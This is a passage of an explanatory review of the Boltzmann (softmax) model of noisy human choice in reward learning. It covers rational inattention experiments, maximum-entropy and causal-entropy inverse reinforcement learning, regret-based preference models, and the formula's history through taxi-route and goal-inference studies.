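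The cyclist's choices would not fit the Boltzmann formula if she thought of two routes at random, possibly the same one twice, and took the better. She would take the river path with probability 0.556, the back streets with 0.333 and the main road with 0.111. The odds are 1.67 to 1 between the first two routes and 3 to 1 between the last two, but the formula requires equal odds because the gaps in reward are equal. Her probabilities would also stay the same if the river path were worth 100 points, since this kind of search depends only on how the routes rank. A system therefore could not infer the size of her preferences from her error rates.

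### Rational inattention

The person in the effort model knows the rewards, but in rational inattention, a theory that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, learning about them takes attention. Matějka and McKay apply the theory to a choice among separate options, which the person makes in three stages.

1. The person starts with prior beliefs about how good each option might be.
2. She decides what to investigate and how thoroughly. The cost is 1/β for each unit by which she expects to reduce the entropy of her beliefs. If she learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price, this is proportional to the number of questions she expects to need.
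3. She picks the option that looks best given what she has learned.

If she investigates optimally, the probability that she picks option c when the true rewards are r is again q(c) exp(βr(c))/Z. Here q(c) is the probability that she will pick c averaged over all the rewards she thinks possible, so it depends on her investigation plan and is no longer a habit that she brings to the choice. Matějka and McKay show that q maximizes the average of ln Z / β under her prior beliefs, so any change in those beliefs can change q.

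Suppose a cyclist new to the city knows that one of two routes, the river path or the main road, is quiet and the other is busy. The quiet route is worth 1 point and the busy one 0. She can look at maps or ask the neighbours. The table shows her optimal behaviour at β = 1 for different prior beliefs.

| Prior probability that the river path is quiet | q for the river path | Takes the river path when it is quiet | Takes the river path when it is busy |
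|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.6 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.482 |
| 0.7 | 0.933 | 0.974 | 0.836 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row matches the ordinary Boltzmann formula. Once the prior probability reaches 0.731, she stops investigating and always takes the river path, because learning enough to change her choice would take more effort than it was worth. An observer who saw her ride along a busy river path every day would be wrong to conclude that she prefers busy paths.

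The ordinary formula holds when the options are exchangeable in the person's prior beliefs, meaning that swapping their labels would not change what she believes. Every option then has the same q, and the other details of her beliefs make no difference. This condition fits a person facing unfamiliar options better than a commuter with years of experience. Showing an annotator two chatbot answers in random order does not guarantee exchangeability, because Matějka and McKay count whatever is immediately apparent about an option as part of the prior. An annotator who sees that one answer is longer, and expects longer answers to be better, does not meet the condition.

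Rational inattention also gives the intuitive answer to the red-bus problem. If the commuter knows in advance that the two buses are equivalent, she treats them as a single option and still drives half the time. Partial similarity between options also affects choice. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, a train has a known reward of 1/2, and each of two buses is equally likely to be fast (worth 1) or slow (worth 0). If the buses always run at the same speed, the traveller takes a bus half the time. If exactly one of them is fast, she ignores the train and tries to find out which bus is fast.

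These results depend on using entropy to measure the cost of information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other information costs, and for a fixed prior, the same theory can produce the choice probabilities of any random utility model with additive noise. Limited attention alone is therefore no reason to prefer the Boltzmann formula to Thurstone's normal curve.

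### Experiments on the cost of attention

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the entropy cost directly. They showed students a screen of 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to how many were red. Students had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could get every answer right. Most payments were points that raised the chance of winning a cash prize.

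In Dean and Neligh's first experiment, 28 students could take a safe option worth 50 points or a gamble worth slightly more than 50 if 51 balls were red and less if 49 were. Few found it worthwhile to count the balls. Dean and Neligh then added an option that was worth 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were. This made counting worthwhile, and students who counted 51 red balls now had a reason to take the original gamble. When 51 balls were red, the gamble's share of choices rose from 28.3% to 55.6%. Under the Boltzmann formula with fixed rewards, or any random utility model in which attention doesn't respond to the options, adding an option can never increase an existing option's share of choices.

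The second experiment is the most important for preference learning. Its 52 students had to say whether 49 or 51 balls were red, for a reward of 5, 40, 70 or 95 points. Because both answers were equally likely to be right, rational inattention with an entropy cost reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann formula with the same β at every reward. Average accuracy was 67% at 5 points, which implies a β of about 0.14 per point. With that β, the students would have made fewer than one mistake in 100,000 at 95 points, but their accuracy was only 75%. An observer who kept the original β would infer that the right answer was worth about 8 points more than the wrong one, when the actual difference was 95.

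Pooling people who differ in how hard they find the task can make accuracy seem to respond too slowly to rewards, so Dean and Neligh also checked each student separately. Of 221 comparisons between two reward levels, 66 showed significantly less improvement in accuracy than the theory predicts and only 8 showed significantly more. β often fell as the stakes rose, even for the same person doing the same task.

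Another experiment, with 23 students, varied the number of red balls more widely but paid only for saying which side of a threshold the number was on. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from the threshold. An entropy cost implies that accuracy should be the same at every distance, because the reward for a right answer is the same. Like the entropy cost, the Boltzmann formula ignores how easy the options are to tell apart, as in the example of the smoother river path.

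The theory did somewhat better when Dean and Neligh changed the prior probabilities. Some students' earlier answers implied that they should stop looking at the screen and always pick the likelier answer, like the cyclist in the last row of the table. About 30% of them did so, compared with 0 to 13% of those who should have kept looking. In their 2023 paper, Dean and Neligh still concluded that the entropy cost failed. The best fit came from a more general cost, which let accuracy respond more flexibly to rewards and made some cases harder to distinguish than others.

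Other researchers have asked whether people allocate attention optimally under any attention cost. *A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the loss from having less time later. Highly skilled players balanced the two, while weaker players spent too long on their moves. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) measured how much people would pay to make a task easier. People offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly understood their own attention costs. Experience and feedback didn't necessarily remove the error.

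## How is the model applied to actions, trajectories and comparisons?

So far, the cyclist has made a single choice among three routes, each with its own reward, but a real ride is a series of turns. To apply the Boltzmann formula to it, a researcher has to decide whether the cyclist chooses one turn at a time or a whole route at once, and how to score each option. Researchers have made these choices differently, and their models can predict different behaviour from the same reward function.

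### Four likelihoods

Ramachandran and Amir treat each action as a separate choice. They score action a in state s by its optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally from then on:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b}\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,b))}$$

The likelihood of a whole ride is the product of the probabilities of the cyclist's choice at each turn. The formula allows her to take a wrong turn, but assumes she makes each choice as if she would take no wrong turns afterwards.

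Soft Q-values assume instead that her later choices follow the Boltzmann rule too:

$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{soft}}(s')\big]$$

$$V^{\text{soft}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s)\Big] = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_a \exp\big(\beta\,Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a)\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state, the expectation averages over chance events, and π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s, is proportional to exp(βQ^soft(s, a)). The logarithm inside the brackets adds 1/β times the entropy of the choice, as in the effort model. Ghosal and colleagues write the soft value without the 1/β, which is correct only when β = 1.

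*Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) describes algorithms of this kind as relaxations of the Bellman equation. In that equation, a state's value equals the value of the best action available in it. The soft value replaces this maximum with a smooth function that exceeds the maximum whenever more than one action is available.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the formula to a whole trajectory ξ, scored by its return r(ξ):

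$$P(\xi) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,r(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'}\exp(\beta\,r(\xi'))}$$

The sum runs over every trajectory the person could have taken, which makes it hard to compute in large problems. If she only has to pick the better of two trajectories, the sum has two terms, and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model with the two returns, r(ξ_A) and r(ξ_B), as the rewards.

### Does an extra path make a turning more attractive?

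Suppose a cyclist can take action a, which leads to a junction with two onward paths, or action b, which leads to a single path. Every path has a return of 1. The optimal Q-values of a and b are both 1, so optimal-Q scoring gives each action a probability of 1/2. Trajectory scoring gives each of the three paths a probability of 1/3, so the cyclist takes a with probability 2/3.

Soft-Q scoring also gives a probability of 2/3 for a. The junction after a has a soft value of 1 + ln 2 / β, where ln 2 / β is an entropy bonus for having two paths to choose from, so the odds in favour of a are 2 to 1 at any β. The soft value formula that Ghosal and colleagues print would instead give odds of 8 to 1 at β = 3.

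Soft-Q and trajectory scoring always agree when actions have no random effects. Each action then has probability exp(β(r + V^soft(s′) − V^soft(s))). Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory cancels all the soft values except the first and the last. The last is zero if the trajectory ends there, so the product is exp(βr(ξ)) divided by exp(βV^soft(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. This divisor is the partition function over whole trajectories.

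Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used a similar road map with three paths to argue against optimal-Q scoring. They pointed out that it can give different probabilities to equally good paths, and that the probabilities can change when the traveller reverses the trip. It can even make the best path less likely than a worse one. The table gives an example of this at β = 1, where the two paths after a return 1.2 and 1.1 and the path after b returns 1.

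| Path | Return | Optimal-Q scoring | Trajectory or soft-Q scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path after a | 1.2 | 0.289 | 0.367 |
| Second path after a | 1.1 | 0.261 | 0.332 |
| Path after b | 1.0 | 0.450 | 0.301 |

But ignoring the number of paths is sometimes correct. If the two paths after *a* were the left and right sides of the same street, we would expect the cyclist to choose *a* half the time, as optimal-Q scoring predicts. Trajectory scoring would repeat the red-bus error by counting one street twice, and so would soft-Q scoring, because its entropy bonus grows with the number of options. The effort model with a uniform default at each junction would subtract ln 2 / β from the value of the junction after *a* and predict a probability of 1/2 for *a*.

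The models also differ in how they treat future mistakes. Suppose a junction offers one road worth 2 and another worth 0. At β = 1, the junction's optimal value is 2 and its soft value is 2.13, so adding the bad road makes the junction more attractive under soft-Q scoring. *Human irrationality* uses a version without the entropy bonus, in which the junction is worth 1.76, the average reward the person will get there given that she will sometimes take the bad road.

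Ziebart, Maas and colleagues compared trajectory scoring with optimal-Q scoring on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, recorded over 12 weeks. They fitted both models to a fifth of the usable trips and tested them on the other 7,403. The most likely route under trajectory scoring shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% under optimal-Q scoring and 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

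The actual routes were also, on a geometric average, nearly three times as probable under trajectory scoring. Some of that advantage may come from the fitting, which considered only a limited class of reasonably good routes. The small difference in route overlap suggests that the choice between the two models matters less for predicting a driver's main route than for estimating how often drivers take other routes.

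### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy IRL replaces the average reward in the maximum entropy argument with averages of features an observer can measure, such as minutes in traffic or number of left turns. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these features and finds the weights in four steps.

1. Add up the features along each recorded trajectory and average the totals over the record.
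2. Start with a guess at the weights θ. Among all the distributions with given feature averages, the one with the most entropy has the form P(ξ) ∝ exp(θ · f(ξ)), where f(ξ) is the list of feature totals for trajectory ξ.
3. Compute the feature averages that the current weights predict.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the record than in the prediction, lower the weight of any that is less common, and repeat until the averages match.

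Suppose the river path has no traffic, the back streets have 10 minutes of it and the main road has 20, and the cyclist's rides average 4.25 minutes of traffic. A weight of zero predicts an average of 10 minutes, so the method lowers the weight until the averages match, at −0.1 per minute. The predicted probabilities of the three routes are then 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as in the original example at β = 1. The method has no separate β because the weights already include it.

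The weights at which the averages match are also the ones that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues add a guarantee from earlier work by Abbeel and Ng. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a system that matches the person's feature averages earns the same average reward as she does, whatever the true weights are. But the fitted weights may not be the true ones. If minutes in traffic and metres of climbing always rose together in the record, for example, we couldn't tell from it which of them the cyclist disliked, and a system that relied on the fitted weights could choose badly in a city where they didn't rise together.

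### Choices with uncertain outcomes

Scoring trajectories causes problems when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose the cyclist can take a road that always gives a reward of 2, or a shortcut over a level crossing that gives 4 if the barrier is up and 0 if it is down. The barrier is equally likely to be up or down, so both options have an expected reward of 2.

For problems like this, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues weight each trajectory by the exponential of its return times the probability of the chance events in it. At β = 1, the road gets a weight of e², or 7.4. The shortcut gets ½e⁴ + ½e⁰, or 27.8, so the cyclist takes it with probability 0.79. A shortcut that was certain to be worth 3.33 would get the same weight.

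The problem gets worse as β rises, because the exponential gives more weight to the best outcome. At β = 3, the formula predicts that she takes the shortcut with probability 0.995. Raising β, which is supposed to measure how well she chooses, therefore also makes her look more attracted to risk. If she actually took the shortcut half the time, an app using this formula with β = 1 and given the value of the shortcut would estimate the road's value at 3.33 points instead of 2.

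The formula goes wrong because it favours lucky trajectories as though the cyclist could choose them. If she takes the crossing, the formula gives a 98% probability that the barrier is up. *Human irrationality* uses the same reweighting of chances to model a person who is too optimistic. Ghosal and colleagues score demonstrations by soft Q-values because a person can't select a trajectory in advance when chance affects where her actions lead.

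Ziebart, Maas and colleagues presented their formula as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Their exact version first fixes the outcome of every chance event, then applies the Boltzmann formula to the trajectories that remain and averages the results. The cyclist would take the shortcut with probability 0.88 when the barrier was going to be up and 0.12 when it was going to be down. The average is 0.5, but both probabilities are calculated as if she knew the barrier's position in advance.

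Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, developed an alternative for situations where information arrives step by step. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define causal entropy as the sum of the entropies of the person's actions, each conditioned on the state she is in when she acts. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes the unpredictability of chance events. A bonus for trajectory entropy would therefore make the shortcut more attractive merely because the barrier is unpredictable. At β = 1, the bonus would add ln 2 to the shortcut's value, and the cyclist would take the shortcut two times out of three.

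Causal entropy leaves chance events out of the bonus, so both options have a soft Q-value of 2 and she takes each half the time. Without chance events, the two kinds of entropy are equal, and maximum causal entropy IRL gives the same answers as the 2008 method.

The procedure for fitting the weights is also similar. Gleave and Toyer describe it as alternating between two steps. The first computes the soft Q-values, and the action probabilities they imply, for the current weights. The second adjusts the weights to reduce the gap between the predicted and observed feature averages. This gives a single reward function, but researchers can also put the soft-Q likelihood into Bayes' rule to get a posterior, as Ghosal and colleagues do.

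Even the causal version assumes that the cyclist knows the true odds and cares only about the average reward. If she avoided the shortcut because she disliked uncertainty, the app would infer that she disliked something about the crossing itself.

### A recipe for other kinds of behaviour

When someone switches a robot off or pushes its arm, she isn't choosing a trajectory in any obvious sense. Jeon and colleagues extend the Boltzmann formula to such cases with a recipe that has two parts. The first is the choice set C, which contains everything the person could have done. The second is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into a robot trajectory, or into a probability distribution over trajectories, so that the reward function can score it:

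$$P(c) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

The formula averages reward over trajectories before taking the exponential. If the cyclist chooses between the road and the shortcut, and ψ maps the shortcut to an even chance of 4 or 0, the formula gives each option a probability of 0.5.

When a person can switch a robot off, the choice set contains two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was going to follow. Pressing the button stands for the robot's trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still until the end of the task. Both trajectories include the reward the robot had already earned, so it cancels.

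Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to reach a goal worth 1 point. It gives equal probability to two hypotheses, that crossing the rug loses 3 points and that it loses none. Its owner can press a button to stop it. Standing still is worth 0, and carrying on is worth −2 if the rug matters and 1 if it doesn't. At β = 1, the owner would press the button with probability 0.88 if the rug matters and 0.27 if it doesn't. If she presses it, the probability that the rug matters rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

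If she does nothing, it falls to 0.14. The recipe treats her inaction as a choice, so the robot learns from it and will draw the wrong conclusion if she was out of the room. Ghosal and colleagues use a different choice set for the same behaviour. In their model, the person sees the robot's whole plan and picks the best moment to stop it, so the timing of the stop also provides information.

When a person corrects a robot by hand, the choice set contains every displacement they could have given the robot's arm at that moment. A displacement has no reward of its own, so the grounding function turns it into a complete trajectory. It takes the robot's planned path, moves one point to where the person pushed it, and keeps the start and end fixed. The rest of the path bends smoothly because the method measures distance between paths in a way that links neighbouring moments.

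If someone pushes the arm five centimetres away from a laptop, the robot compares the resulting path with those that smaller and larger pushes would have produced. It learns that she wanted more distance and that five centimetres was probably about enough. It learns nothing about how much she values the goal, because all the paths it compares end there. This form of the formula leaves out the effort of pushing, so if she stopped at five centimetres because the arm was stiff, the robot would infer that she wanted only that much distance.

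Jeon and colleagues apply the recipe to several other kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an instruction | Instructions the person could have given | A random trajectory that complies with the instruction |
| Rewarding or punishing a robot | Reward, punishment | The robot's trajectory for reward, the trajectory the person expected for punishment |
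| Leaving a room in some state | States the room could be in | A random past trajectory that would have led to that state |
| Writing a reward function | Reward functions the designer could have written | The robot's behaviour in training under that reward function |

A robot can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each kind, if the observations are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues also suggest that a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give is informative. For example, if she switched the robot off when she could have corrected it by hand, a small correction probably would not have fixed its plan.

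The recipe gives assumptions a common format but doesn't show that they are right. Jeon and colleagues had to modify some earlier methods to fit it, including the one for learning from the state of a room. They also warn that because nobody observes the choice set, the assumed one may be wrong, which would distort what the robot learns.

### Summed reward or regret?

Researchers often ask people to compare short segments of trajectories. The person sees both options, which seems to avoid these difficulties, but a segment's summed reward leaves out where the segment started and ended.

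Suppose the cyclist is ten minutes from home and loses a point for every minute she rides. In one segment she rides towards home for two minutes, and in the other she rides away from it for two minutes. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the formula predicts that people will be indifferent between them. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar example and expect most people to prefer the segment that makes progress.

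They propose replacing summed reward with regret, which in their model means the expected return that the actions in a segment gave up compared with acting optimally. If V*(s) is the expected return from acting optimally from state s onwards, and actions have no random effects, the regret of a segment σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

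The segment towards home has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0, and the one away from home has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. Knox and colleagues put negative regret in the exponent, so at β = 1 the formula predicts that people will prefer the segment towards home 98% of the time. If two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the task, their starting values cancel and their final values are zero, so summed reward and regret give the same prediction.

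When chance affects outcomes, the regret of each action is V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which doesn't depend on whether the person was lucky. Buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins, but the summed reward is higher if it wins. For two actions in the same state, V*(s) cancels, and the model becomes Ramachandran and Amir's optimal-Q scoring applied to two options. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how researchers ask the question.

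Even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which action is better, depending on how people judge outcomes. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. People who judged by summed reward and never made mistakes would rank a win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above a loss in both cases, so their answers could never show which action was better. People who judged by regret would prefer the risky action when the prize is 11 and the safe one when it is 9.

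Boltzmann errors would in theory solve this problem for summed reward, because the error rate depends on the size of the prize. At β = 1, people would choose the safe outcome over a win about 17 times in a million if the prize were 11 and 123 times in a million if it were 9. Nobody could collect enough comparisons of that pair to measure this difference reliably.

Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so errors in those comparisons can't reveal the constant. But it can reverse the best behaviour in a task that ends when the person reaches a goal. If the cyclist gained a point per minute instead of losing one, her best plan would be never to go home. Comparisons based on regret can distinguish the two reward functions, because V* changes when the best plan changes.

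### What people preferred

Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out which model describes people better. A van earned 50 dollars for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid one or two dollars for most moves. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After excluding people who hadn't understood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

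The researchers had set the rewards themselves, so they could test each model's predictions directly. For each model, they fitted a scaling factor on the rewards, which is equivalent to fitting β, and measured the average loss on answers not used in the fitting. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's answer.

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
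|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric average. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward, but neither model was much better than guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people also tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, as the regret model predicts.

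The researchers then used the answers to learn reward functions. With fewer than about a hundred preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With several hundred, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model usually did slightly better. If anything, the data favored summed reward, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help that model. Without those pairs, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

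The researchers had taught these people the rules and the rewards, which favours the regret model because it assumes that people can recognize good decisions. The best move was still hard to find from most positions, so the regret model did well even though people couldn't always meet that assumption. Someone judging an unfamiliar task may have little idea what optimal behaviour looks like, and her answers may then fit the summed-reward model or neither model.

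Regret also takes more computation to use. Each time the learning algorithm changes its estimate of the reward, it has to recompute the optimal behaviour, and Knox and colleagues relied on an approximation to make this practical. Summed reward needs only addition, and researchers still use it. For example, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model to features added up along each trajectory.

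## Why did the model become the default?

Ease of computation also helps explain why the Boltzmann formula became standard. According to Ghosal and colleagues, several groups adopted it at about the same time for different reasons. Cognitive scientists wanted to explain how people read each other's intentions, while machine learning researchers wanted to learn from demonstrations that contained mistakes. Researchers who later worked with comparisons adopted the same formula.

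### How people read each other's goals

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposed that people work out what someone wants by assuming that she acts more or less rationally and reasoning backwards from her actions. This idea became known as inverse planning. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) used the Boltzmann formula to predict actions from goals. The model scored each move by the expected distance the agent would travel afterwards if it kept choosing in the same noisy way.

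*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared the model with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 16 people watched animations of an "alien", a dot moving across a grid with three goals, A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each goal. When the alien walked round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to B, people thought B unlikely, but they quickly changed their minds if it then turned towards B.

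In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The table shows how well four versions of the model predicted the ratings, and the β at which each fitted best.

| What the model assumes about the alien | Correlation, first experiment | β | Correlation, second experiment | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
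| It occasionally changes its goal | 0.97 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| It may visit another place on the way to its goal | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| It may pick a new goal after every move | 0.96 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 2.5 |

If the alien loses one point for each straight step, then at β = 2 it is about 7 times as likely to choose a given move as one that makes its expected journey one square longer. At β = 0.5, it is only about 1.6 times as likely. The model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as a mistake, so it needs a low β. Models with other explanations for detours attribute fewer of them to mistakes. The best-fitting β therefore depends partly on what the rest of the model leaves out.

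In the third experiment, 23 people watched up to four journeys by the same alien and predicted its route from a new starting point. When the alien repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same spot, people expected it to do so again. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the model that allowed for such a stop, at β = 5, and about zero with those of the model with one fixed goal. Baker and colleagues attribute the higher β to the less noisy paths in this experiment.

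The experiments support inverse planning, but they are weak evidence for the Boltzmann formula itself. All four models used it, so the experiments didn't compare it with any other account of mistakes. The exact β also mattered little. In the first of the 2007 paper's two experiments, the correlation for one fixed goal stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 as β rose from 0.25 to 4. Letting the alien change its goal raised the correlation to as much as 0.98.

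A bigger problem for preference learning is that the participants in these experiments didn't choose any paths; they judged paths that the researchers had designed for the aliens. A β of 2 describes how many mistakes observers expect an alien to make, which may differ from how many mistakes people make. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants in the second experiment may have expected noisier behaviour because the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

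They leave open how closely people's intuitive model of action matches how people act, and suggest that the model may be simpler than reality, as intuitive physics is. A robot that used the model might draw the same conclusions as a human onlooker, and both could be wrong.

### Learning from imperfect drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning began by assuming that the demonstrator behaved perfectly, as in Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithms. Ziebart and colleagues explain that two later methods had trouble when the demonstrator made mistakes. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng proposed finding behaviour with the same feature averages as the demonstrations, but many behaviours can have the same averages, and their method gave no reason to prefer one of them. Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, looks for a reward function that makes the demonstrated route clearly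 better than every alternative. Often no such function exists, because either the demonstrator made mistakes or the model leaves out something that affected her choice.

The Boltzmann formula solved two problems in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL): how to allow for a demonstrator's mistakes, and how to choose among the many distributions over behavior that fit the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir used the formula as the likelihood in their Bayesian method, so a mistake made a reward function less probable without ruling it out. Maximum-entropy IRL kept Abbeel and Ng's requirement that the learned behavior match the demonstrator's average features, and chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that met it.

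Ziebart and colleagues believed that their study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers was the largest IRL problem anyone had tackled. Their road map had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They divided more than 3,000 hours of GPS recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They described each route by 22 features, which were the miles driven on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind, and learned a weight for each feature.

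The researchers then gave each model the start and destination of trips that were not in its training data. The table shows how often at least 90% of the predicted route, by distance, matched the route the driver took.

| Model | How it explains the drivers' routes | Trips matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | Drivers minimize travel time | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | Drivers' routes are clearly the best | 46.6% |
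| Optimal-Q scoring | Drivers make Boltzmann errors at each turn | 50.4% |
| Trajectory scoring | Drivers make Boltzmann errors over whole routes | 53.0% |

Both Boltzmann models did better than maximum margin planning, although even the best model missed nearly half of the trips by this standard. The test shows that the Boltzmann models learned more useful costs, but because it uses only one predicted route per trip, it provides little evidence about whether drivers' mistakes follow the formula. Testing the formula would require comparing the predicted probabilities of different routes. Maximum margin planning doesn't produce probabilities, so the researchers could make that comparison only between the two Boltzmann models. They also couldn't check the learned costs against the drivers' true preferences, which were unknown.

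Probabilities made other predictions possible. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used similar taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination given the first part of the route. The last of these is the same problem as guessing where an alien is heading.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Showing a robot what to do can be much harder than picking the better of two movements. Ghosal and colleagues describe how researchers, inspired by the way economists study preferences, began to use comparisons as well as demonstrations. The researchers hardly had to change the Boltzmann formula, which was easier to compute with only two options.

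In robotics, the reward is often a weighted sum of a few features, such as the arm's distance from a laptop. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a neural network instead, so nobody had to list the relevant features in advance. They trained simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's comparisons of short clips. Research on demonstrations had already moved in the same direction. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the maximum-entropy method to neural networks and notes that much earlier work relied on hand-selected features. Developers of language models later applied the comparison method to written answers.

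### What makes the formula convenient?

A learning algorithm needs to know how to change the reward function when it predicts a choice badly. If θ stands for the parameters of the reward function, the Boltzmann formula gives

$$\nabla_\theta \ln P(c) = \beta\Big(\nabla_\theta r(c) - \sum_{c'} P(c')\,\nabla_\theta r(c')\Big)$$

For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the bracket is the chosen option's features minus the model's predicted average. Suppose the cycling app gives each minute in traffic a weight of −0.1, with β = 1, and therefore predicts an average of 4.25 minutes in traffic. If the cyclist takes the river path, which has no traffic, the gradient is 0 − 4.25, and the app makes the weight more negative. If she takes the main road, which has 20 minutes of traffic, the gradient is 20 − 4.25, and the app raises the weight. The same formula works for a neural network, because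 standard software can compute the gradient of the network's reward.

A model of perfect choice gives the algorithm much less help, because a small change in the weight usually leaves the best route the same and so doesn't change the likelihood. When the best route does change, the likelihood jumps.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log-likelihood of a choice at β = 1 is

$$\ln P(c) = \theta\cdot f(c) - \ln\sum_{c'}\exp\big(\theta\cdot f(c')\big)$$

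The first term is linear in θ, and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials subtracted from it is convex, so the result is concave and has no separate lower peaks where an algorithm could get stuck. With a single feature, the second derivative is minus the variance of that feature under the predicted choices. For the cyclist's minutes in traffic, the second derivative is about −42.

Ziebart and colleagues claim this guarantee only for problems without chance events. It generally doesn't hold for optimal-Q scoring, because the best plan changes with the weights, so the Q-values are not linear in them. It doesn't hold for neural networks either. For choices between two options, Thurstone's normal curve also gives a concave log-likelihood, so concavity is no reason to prefer the Boltzmann formula to his.

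The exponential has a more distinctive advantage when the options are whole trajectories. A city has far too many routes to list, but the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so an algorithm can compute the partition function one road at a time, as the method for the taxi data does.

1. Give the destination a value of 1.
2. Work backwards from it. Multiply the exponential of each road's reward by the value of the junction it leads to, and add up the results for all the roads leaving a junction to get that junction's value.
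3. Divide each road's result by the value of the junction it leaves. This gives the probability that the driver takes that road.
4. Work forwards from the start with these probabilities to find how often she is likely to use each road. This gives the predicted feature averages.

A driver who passes 20 junctions in a row, each with two roads to the next, has 1,048,576 possible routes, but the algorithm needs to process only 40 roads. If each route instead had its own independent, normally distributed noise, this shortcut would not work, because the probabilities would not factor into products.

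The formula also adds only one number, β, to the reward function, and many researchers don't estimate it. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues' recipe also puts different kinds of feedback in a common format, so a robot can combine them. Any other model that gives probabilities would allow this too, but a researcher would have to design a likelihood for each kind of feedback.

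### Is the formula also more accurate?

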